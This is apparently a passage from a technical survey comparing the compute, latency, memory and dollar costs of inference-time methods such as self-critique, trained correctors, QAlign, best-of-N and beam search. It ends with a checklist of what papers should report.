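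If the corrector decoded 2.04 times as fast, the running example would take about 3.7 seconds instead of 4.9. A trained corrector might do better, since Ji and colleagues first train theirs to copy answers unchanged and then to correct them. *Reuse or Generate?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports speedups of up to 13 times for code editing, but these are a less suitable guide because the system also uses a specially trained draft model and sometimes accepts tokens that weren't the large model's first choice.

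A phrase that recurs by chance can also trigger copying by mistake. Eisenstadt, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, found that accidental repeats caused more than half of all copy attempts in reasoning-heavy tasks. They trained a small classifier on the model's internal state to detect when the model is really copying. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) reports that unselective copying ran about 14% faster than plain decoding on medical and legal text but used at least as much energy. Proposing text only after a match of three or more tokens saved energy.

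### Self-critique and revision

A model that criticises its own draft needs no second set of weights and can continue from its own cache. With a 500-token critique and a 500-token revision, one round brings the total to 2,500 tokens, or 1.7 times one response. That is less than the trained corrector takes, but the user waits longer (7.3 seconds) because the model writes three texts in sequence instead of two.

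With three rounds, the model writes seven texts:

| | Tokens | FLOPs compared with one response | Time on an idle H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rounds, with the cache kept | 4,500 | 3 times | 17.1 s |
| Three rounds, rereading the conversation at every call | 21,000 | 14 times | 17.6 s |
| Seven independent answers in one batch | 4,500 | 3 times | 2.5 s |

The pipeline can lose the cache if the critique request puts a new instruction before the conversation. This multiplies the FLOPs by almost five but adds only half a second, since prefill is fast.

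The method in the last row uses the same number of tokens as self-critique but takes about a seventh of the time. Self-critique is therefore worth the extra time only if its answers are clearly better.

### Sampling against self-correction

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested two correction pipelines, Self-Refine and Reflexion, on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models answered 150 grade-school problems from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times. In Reflexion, the model judges whether its answer is correct and, if it judges the answer wrong, reflects on the mistake and tries again. Mirzaei also ran a forced version of Reflexion that always completes three rounds.

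The table compares each method with a majority vote over independent answers that uses the same number of generated tokens. To estimate the vote's accuracy, Mirzaei generated 16 answers per question and repeatedly drew subsets of eight sizes, from 1 to 16 answers. Linear interpolation between these estimates gives the vote's accuracy at each method's token count, including tokens used for critiques. Each entry is the method's accuracy minus the vote's, in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval. An asterisk marks differences that remain significant after a correction for testing several methods in the same setting.

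| Model and test | Self-Refine | Forced Reflexion | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −6.3 (−11.5 to −1.2) | −5.0 (−11.1 to +1.1) | +3.9 (−1.2 to +8.9) |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | −6.3 (−11.8 to −0.8) | −9.0 (−15.3 to −2.7)* | +1.7 (−3.2 to +6.8) |
| 3B, GSM8K | −4.7 (−8.5 to −1.3)* | −5.3 (−9.6 to −1.3)* | −1.4 (−5.0 to +2.0) |
| 3B, MATH-500 | −5.1 (−10.5 to +0.1) | −4.2 (−10.3 to +1.8) | −1.5 (−7.0 to +4.1) |
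| 7B, GSM8K | −3.6 (−6.9 to −0.9)* | −5.5 (−10.2 to −1.2)* | Not tested |
| 7B, MATH-500 | −6.3 (−11.1 to −2.0)* | −10.1 (−15.0 to −5.7)* | Not tested |

The study's 36 comparisons also covered methods such as debate between copies of a model. None of the 36 results was significantly better than voting, and ten were significantly worse. Only two of those ten remained significant after a stricter correction for all 36 tests. The consistent direction of the differences is therefore more convincing than most of the individual results.

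Self-Refine generated about five to six times as many tokens as a single answer. Its accuracy equaled that of a single answer in five of the six settings and was lower in the sixth. Most of the accuracy gap between Self-Refine and voting with the same number of tokens therefore comes from voting's improvement over a single answer.

Reflexion looks better in the table partly because it often stopped after the first answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model marked all 300 of its first answers correct, so it never made a second attempt. The 3-billion-parameter model stopped after its first answer on 77% of GSM8K problems and 31% of MATH-500 problems. A gate in front of a trained corrector could also let most drafts through uncorrected, so any report of its cost should state how often it sends drafts for correction.

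The limit of 1,024 tokens per call cut some answers short on MATH-500, which may have affected the results. On the questions that every method answered, Self-Refine's deficit with the 7-billion-parameter model shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant.

### Matching on time instead of tokens

On an idle GPU, self-correction would compare worse with voting at equal latency than at equal token count. With the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, Self-Refine generated an average of 2,627 tokens in sequence. A batch of 16 answers would finish within 1,024 decode steps, even if one reached the token limit. The fair comparison at equal latency is therefore with a vote over at least 16 answers. A 16-answer vote was correct on 74.4% of problems, 7.7 points above Self-Refine's 66.7%, compared with a gap of 6.3 points at equal tokens. The gap grows only slightly because each extra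 vote improves accuracy less.

On a full server, GPU time follows the number of tokens more closely, so Mirzaei's comparison roughly holds. Because the comparison omits input tokens, it favours self-correction in software that doesn't keep the cache.

### From mathematics to safety

These results don't transfer directly to a trained safety corrector. Majority voting isn't an option for open-ended replies, where Mirzaei points out that self-criticism may do better because a critique can improve a reply in many small ways. The study also used small models with no special training in correction.

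Training the corrector seems to matter. Ji and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter Aligner with self-critique on four generators, and Aligner improved harmlessness more on all four. With GPT-4, the margin over the original draft was 26.9 points for Aligner and 15.3 for self-critique. Self-critique made one of the smaller generators less safe. Constitutional AI's revision prompts, which have a model check its answer against written principles, did better than Aligner on one of the four generators.

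Ji and colleagues didn't give these methods equal budgets, though, and they measured improvement over a single draft. A stricter test would compare the corrector with best-of-N under the same budget, but the N that fits depends heavily on the unit used to measure that budget. In the running example, best-of-2 with full sharing takes slightly more FLOPs than the corrector (4,000 tokens against 3,500). At equal waiting time on an idle GPU, best-of-N could use about 115 candidates. A corrector could easily beat best-of-2 and still lose to best-of-115.

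### Resampling part of a response

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, present QAlign, which repeatedly replaces the ending of a response. Each step works as follows:

1. Choose a random position in the current response.
2. Have the generator write a new ending from that position.
3. Score the result and accept it with probability min(1, e<sup>(r′ − r)/β</sup> × L/L′).

Here r and L are the current response's reward and length, r′ and L′ are the new version's, and β controls how strongly the reward affects the choice. If both versions are the same length, QAlign always accepts a new version with a higher reward and sometimes accepts one with a lower reward. After many steps, the responses follow a distribution that favours high rewards without moving too far from the generator's usual output. QAlign then returns the most common answer or, for open-ended tasks, the response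 most similar to the others.

Regenerating a response from a chosen position replaces half of it on average, so a chain of T responses with L tokens each requires generating about (T + 1)L/2 tokens, compared with TL for independent samples. Both the generator and the reward model can reuse their caches up to the chosen position.

| 16 responses in the running example | Best-of-16 | QAlign |
|---|---|---|
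| Generated tokens | 8,000 | 4,250 |
| FLOPs compared with one response, everything shared | 12 times | 7 times |
| Decode steps in sequence | 500 | 4,250 |
| Time on an idle H100 | 2.8 s | About 21 s |

A count of 16 samples therefore overstates the generation QAlign requires by nearly a factor of two, and doesn't show that the wait is more than seven times as long. It also overstates how varied the samples are. Faria and Smith set β so that QAlign accepts about half the new endings, and each rejection repeats the previous response. A chain of 16 would therefore contain only about eight or nine different responses, many with the same opening.

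With 1,024 responses per question, QAlign averaged 67.1% over five tests, compared with 62.3% for a majority vote and 53.5% for best-of-N. Faria and Smith also plot the error rate against FLOPs. This measure accounts for the shorter generation, but not for the delay from generating responses one after another. In the running example, a chain of 1,024 responses would take about 20 minutes on an idle H100, whereas generating and scoring 1,024 independent responses would take about 40 seconds.

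Several shorter chains could run in parallel. Four chains of four responses would generate 5,000 tokens and take about 7.5 seconds, including the wait for the slowest chain. But each chain would have only three chances to improve on its first draft, so the result would be closer to ordinary sampling.

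## Comparing methods on one set of costs

Correction takes fewer FLOPs than best-of-16 but more time, so either method can look better if a paper reports only FLOPs or only time. Dehghani and colleagues found the same problem in image recognition. EfficientNet models were among the best for accuracy at a given number of FLOPs, while Swin Transformers were the most accurate at a given throughput. Dehghani and colleagues recommend plotting quality against every available measure of cost and limiting any claim of efficiency to the exact setup tested.

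### The procedure

1. Fix the models, prompts, length limits and quality measure, and set a target quality.
2. Describe the serving setup, including the hardware, software, batch size and what each model keeps in its cache.
3. Tune every method and its baseline with equal effort.
4. Record all the costs of each request, including discarded candidates, scoring and failed calls.
5. Plot quality against each cost, with one curve per method.
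6. Repeat the measurements at more than one load.

Equal tuning is easy to neglect. Dehghani and colleagues reject the claim that one method performs almost as well as another at a much lower training cost unless someone has also tried to make the other one cheaper. Likewise, at inference, a new method that nearly matches best-of-64 at a quarter of the cost offers little benefit if best-of-16 does the same.

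Matching budgets can also weaken a baseline. Dehghani and colleagues describe an equal-compute comparison in which researchers shrank the baseline language model to 20 million parameters, while the proposed model had 425 million. A comparison of search methods would be similarly unfair if only the new method's reward model kept its cache.

A curve of quality against time is more useful than a single point because a method that reaches one quality level sooner than another may take longer to reach a slightly higher level, or never reach it. Liang and colleagues measured their pruning method, STEP, with 16, 32 and 64 attempts per problem. On one set of competition problems, it reached 70% accuracy in about 40% of the time that a majority vote took to reach 65%. Readers can use such curves to compare accuracy at a fixed time or time at a fixed accuracy.

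Timing needs some care too. In *Sample Count Is Not Enough*, Kashaniyan and Jannesari ran two warm-up generations before they started timing. They also reversed the order of the schedules in one of three repetitions, in case the GPU's temperature or the order itself affected the results.

When repeating a test under load, researchers should keep the request rate constant rather than the GPU utilization. At 1.4 requests per second, one H100 in the running example would be about 10% utilized with single responses, 24% with correction and 94% with best-of-16. Testing each method at 50% utilization would hide this difference, because each would be serving a different number of users.

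### The running example in one table

The table assumes that software shares or keeps every cache it can. Beam search runs for ten rounds of 50 tokens, with 16 branches per round and four survivors.

| | One response | Best-of-16 | Beam search | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 2.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 5.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Compared with one response | 1 | 12 times | 12 times | 2.3 times |
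| Peak cache | 188 MiB | 1,125 MiB | 900 MiB | 250 MiB |
| Extra weights in memory | None | 16 GB | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Latency, idle GPU | 2.4 s | 2.8 s | 2.8 s | 4.9 s |
| Time to first token, idle GPU | 0.03 s | 2.8 s | 0.6 to 2.8 s | 2.5 s |
| GPU time, full server | 73 ms | 674 ms | 620 ms | 171 ms |

Correction uses about a fifth as many FLOPs as best-of-16, but on an idle GPU the user waits 1.75 times as long for the complete answer. On a full server, the methods again rank in the same order by GPU time as by FLOPs. One H100 can complete about 5.8 requests per second with correction, compared with 1.5 with best-of-16. Users also see the first words slightly sooner with correction.

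The peak cache is the most cache that must be in memory at once. Best-of-16 can delete the generator's cache before scoring begins, while beam search needs both models' caches until the last round. Beam search can show its first step after 0.6 seconds if all four beams kept after the second round start with that step. Otherwise, the user waits longer, possibly until the end.

Less efficient software can change the order. If the reward model keeps nothing between rounds, beam search takes 9.0 seconds, longer than correction.

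These figures compare the methods only on FLOPs, latency and memory. Best-of-16 uses the same resources with a reward model that picks good answers as with an equally large one that picks bad answers, and so does a corrector whether it improves the draft or makes it worse. Judging whether a method is worth the resources it uses requires testing its answers.

### Combining quality, tokens and time in one score

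A weighted score reduces each method to a single number by subtracting its costs from its quality. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, use such a score to choose a method for each question:

U = a − λ<sub>T</sub>T − λ<sub>L</sub>L.

Here a is accuracy, T is the number of output tokens and L is the time in seconds for generation and scoring. The weights λ<sub>T</sub> and λ<sub>L</sub> are the amounts of accuracy the user would give up to save one token and one second, respectively.

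The choice of weights can determine which method is preferable. Suppose a user would give up one percentage point of accuracy to save one second and doesn't care about tokens. In the running example, best-of-16 would have to be 0.4 points more accurate than a single response to justify its extra time, and correction would have to be 2.5 points more accurate. If the user would instead give up one point to save 1,000 output tokens and didn't care about time, best-of-16 would need a gain of 7.5 points and correction only 0.5.

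Huang and colleagues tested the score on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model and one A100 GPU. The system could choose majority voting, best-of-N or beam search, with different numbers of candidates. Before answering a question, it used a small neural network to predict each option's accuracy, a, from the question and the method's settings. It estimated tokens, T, and time, L, from each option's average on the training questions.

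Beam search was the most accurate method, but it used far more tokens and time than best-of-N or majority voting. When the penalties on tokens and time were low, the system often chose beam search. As they rose, it moved most questions to methods that used less of both, and to smaller N. Choosing a method for each question gave a better trade-off than using one method throughout. With no penalty on tokens and a small one on time, accuracy reached nearly 50%, at about 40 seconds per question.

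The averages worked almost as well as the true costs, which suggests that cost depended mainly on the method rather than the question. But Huang and colleagues measured the averages while running one question at a time, so they could be badly wrong on a busy GPU. In *ATEST*, Kashaniyan and Jannesari tested a cost model that they had similarly fitted in advance. Its average error was 26% on an idle GPU and 283% under high load. Adding the GPU's current state as an input cut the high-load error to 55%, but the error at medium load was still 130%.

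The token term also omits the tokens the reward model processes, even though that model is almost five times as large as the generator. In the running example, best-of-16 and beam search both generate 8,000 tokens, so T would be the same for both even if beam search took 142 times the FLOPs of one response. Only the latency term would reflect any of the extra computation.

For open-ended answers, Huang and colleagues suggest using reward scores or human preferences for *a*. But reward models have no common scale, so a weight chosen for one would mean something different with another.

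*The Price of Thinking* (2026) avoids weights by dividing total cost by the number of correct answers. That measure can favour a less accurate method. A method that costs one cent per attempt and is right 50% of the time costs 2 cents per correct answer. A method that costs two cents per attempt and is right 90% of the time costs 2.2 cents per correct answer, so the first ranks higher although it is wrong five times as often. This ranking would be hard to defend for a safety method, where a wrong answer may do harm.

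### Choosing an operating point

A developer has to choose one method and one setting. Fixed limits on FLOPs, latency and memory are often a better starting point than weights in a combined score, because some requirements can't be traded against quality. A model that doesn't fit in memory can't run, and an answer that arrives after a voice assistant has timed out is useless.

A weighted score can also miss the best choice under a time limit. Suppose three settings take 1, 2 and 3 seconds and reach 60%, 64% and 70% accuracy. With any fixed penalty per second, either the fastest or the slowest setting has the highest score. At five points per second, for example, both score 55 and the middle one scores 54. But if answers must arrive within 2 seconds, the middle setting is the most accurate option. A quality-cost curve includes it, so a developer with a 2-second limit can find it.

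A developer can first discard every setting that exceeds the available memory or misses the latency limit at the busiest expected load. The limit should apply to the 95th percentile as well as the average, because methods that wait for their longest candidate have slow requests that an average hides. Among the remaining settings, a developer with a fixed quality target can choose the one that meets it with the least compute, and a developer with a fixed compute budget can choose the one with the highest quality within it. The chosen setting then needs a test on new prompts, because the best of many settings on one set of prompts usually owes part of its score to luck.

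In the running example, a lightly used service that must answer within 3 seconds could use best-of-16 but not correction. A service that handles four requests per second on one H100, with a longer time limit, could use correction, but best-of-16 would need almost three times the available GPU time. In both cases, the method would also have to improve the answers enough to be worth using.

### Working out the cost in dollars

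For a customer of a commercial model, the budget is usually in dollars. Providers charge different prices for input tokens, output tokens and input that is already in their cache. *AppSci-Bench*, a 2026 test of AI agents, calculates the cost as

(p<sub>in</sub> × uncached input + p<sub>cached</sub> × cached input + p<sub>out</sub> × output) / 1,000,000,

where each p is a price per million tokens. The researchers rebuilt their costs from token logs because the dollar amounts in their run records didn't consistently cover every call.

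*Science Prediction Universe* (2026) adds a fourth price, for writing input to the cache, and gives the October 2026 dates of its price checks. It leaves out the cost of the GPUs and software containers that the researchers ran themselves. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* includes generation and verification but has no separate price for cached tokens, so it may overstate the bill for methods that read the same text repeatedly.

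The ratio between input and output prices can affect a comparison. In the running example, with every call sent separately and no cache discount, best-of-16 costs 32 times as much as one response when input and output have the same price. When output costs five times as much as input, best-of-16 costs only 23 times as much as one response, because reward models mostly process input.

Cache discounts are large but don't always apply. In the October price list, reading a cached token cost between 2% and 20% of the normal input price, depending on the provider. According to *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), the minimum prompt length for a discount in January 2026 was 1,024 tokens for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4,096 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the 1,000-token prompt in the running example would have been too short for all three.

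When cached text is discounted, the bill depends on whether the text is still in the cache. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (Cochran, 2026) estimates that this alone can change the dollar cost of identical work by a factor of about 12.5, the ratio between the study's prices for writing to the cache ($6.25 per million tokens) and reading from it ($0.50). Cochran therefore reports the bill alongside a token count that excludes cache reads. The study also recalculates costs for empty and full caches, and the cheaper system stays cheaper in both cases.

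### Why a price list doesn't measure hardware use

Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists output tokens at five times the price of input tokens for most current Claude models. In the running example, an output token takes the same FLOPs as an input token, but about 2.5 times the GPU time on a full server and about 150 times the GPU time on an idle GPU, so no single price ratio could match all three.

Prices also vary for the same model. Anthropic charges $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, $10 if the customer can wait for batch processing and $40 in a faster mode. With Claude Haiku 5.5, every token costs five times as much once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, although going one token over that limit barely changes the computation.

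Providers can change prices overnight for business reasons. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) reports that DeepSeek raised the price of a million output tokens from its V4-Flash model from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak hours and $0.66 at other times. The company wanted customers to move work to less congested periods. Because of this pricing, the SELF-POT comparison of DeepSeek with Claude Opus reverses between peak and off-peak hours.

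Prices can still be close to hardware costs where several companies offer the same open model. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimated that providers of Llama 3 models charged less than twice what they would pay to rent the GPUs. It assumed that an H100 rents for $2 per hour, and the running example's hardware cost uses the same rent. The last row of the table instead prices every model at Claude Sonnet 5.5's rates of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. That row assumes separate calls, no cache discount and an API that can continue a partial answer.

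| Cost of 1,000 requests | One response | Best-of-16 | Beam search | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU rent, idle | $1.36 | $1.56 | $1.56 | $2.73 |
| GPU rent, full server | $0.04 | $0.37 | $0.34 | $0.10 |
| Token prices | $7 | $160 | $880 | $15 |

The rows use different models, so only the ratios within each row are comparable. Correction is the most expensive method on an idle GPU and the cheapest of the three on a full server, even though the rent is the same. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) likewise found that, on fixed hardware, the cost per token depends mainly on how many requests arrive per second. Beam search is by far the most expensive under token prices because it resends the whole text at each step. Cache discounts would greatly reduce its bill.

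Energy per token has a similar problem. Services charge by the token, but *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) points out that a GPU uses energy the whole time it serves a batch. A lower figure per token may therefore mean only that the same energy was divided among more tokens.

### If timings don't carry over to other machines

Some researchers prefer FLOPs out of a justified concern that a time measured on one machine may not be reproducible on another. Dehghani and colleagues mention a technique that cuts a network's FLOPs by 75% but can make it slower on GPUs, because GPU software handles one large matrix multiplication better than several small ones. They also describe a chip that pads inputs to a multiple of 128, which can increase memory use by up to 50%.

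Without timings, a comparison would not show the difference between generating sixteen answers in parallel and generating them one after another. Instead of leaving timings out, it is better to publish the details that determine them, so that others can recalculate them. For example, a reader may have a GPU with half the H100's memory bandwidth and the same arithmetic speed. From the token counts, batch sizes and cache use in the running example, that reader can estimate 5.3 seconds for best-of-16 and 9.7 for correction, instead of 2.8 and 4.9. Both times nearly double, but best-of-16 is still faster.

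Measured ratios can be stable on similar machines. Kashaniyan and Jannesari compared generating eight answers in one batch with generating them in eight separate calls, and repeated the comparison on three A100 machines per model. The separate calls took 5.85 to 5.97 times as long on average with Phi-3-mini, and 5.50 to 5.53 times as long with Qwen. They don't assume that these ratios hold for other types of GPU or for software with continuous batching.

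Cache behaviour is the detail most likely to reverse a result. *Think or Remember* (Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that send their growing transcript back to the model at every call. Dropping the model's earlier reasoning from that transcript makes it shorter, but the server must then reprocess the text after the gap.

In calculations on the same recorded runs of Qwen3-8B in a simulated science environment, dropping the reasoning cost 1.74 times as much as keeping it when the server could reuse the cache for text the model had written. When the server reused nothing, dropping it cost only 0.34 times as much. The agent's output tokens were identical in both calculations, so a paper that reported only output tokens would not show which policy cost less.

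Operation counts can be recalculated more reliably than running times. Wisznia and colleagues predicted the number of operations for 648 requests, and their predictions matched the serving software's counts in every case. They don't convert operations to seconds, because decoding time also depends on batch size. Time estimates based on bandwidth can also be far off. Chen measured only 30% of the predicted speed on an H100.

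Some methods also do different work on different machines. ATEST draws fewer samples when the GPU is busy, so a log from an idle GPU doesn't show how many samples it would draw, or how accurate it would be, under load. Such methods must be rerun for each setup, while a log from ordinary best-of-N with fixed N can be reused.

### A reporting checklist

A paper that compares inference-time methods should report:

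- each model's size, active parameters and numerical precision, including scorers and correctors
- the prompts, the quality measure and its uncertainty, and how much tuning each method and baseline received
- the average and 95th-percentile lengths of prompts and responses
- the number of candidates, the calls per request, the candidates per call and which calls must wait for others
- uncached input, cached input and output tokens for every model, including failed calls and discarded text
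- what each model keeps in its cache between calls, and whether candidates share one copy and one read of the prompt
- the type and number of GPUs, the software versions, the batch size, the request rate and any other work on the same GPUs
- FLOPs, peak memory, throughput, time to first token, and average and 95th-percentile latency, with a note of what the timings include
- the source and date of any prices, with cache, batch and peak-hour rates
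- the cost of training, calibration and tuning, separately from the cost per request
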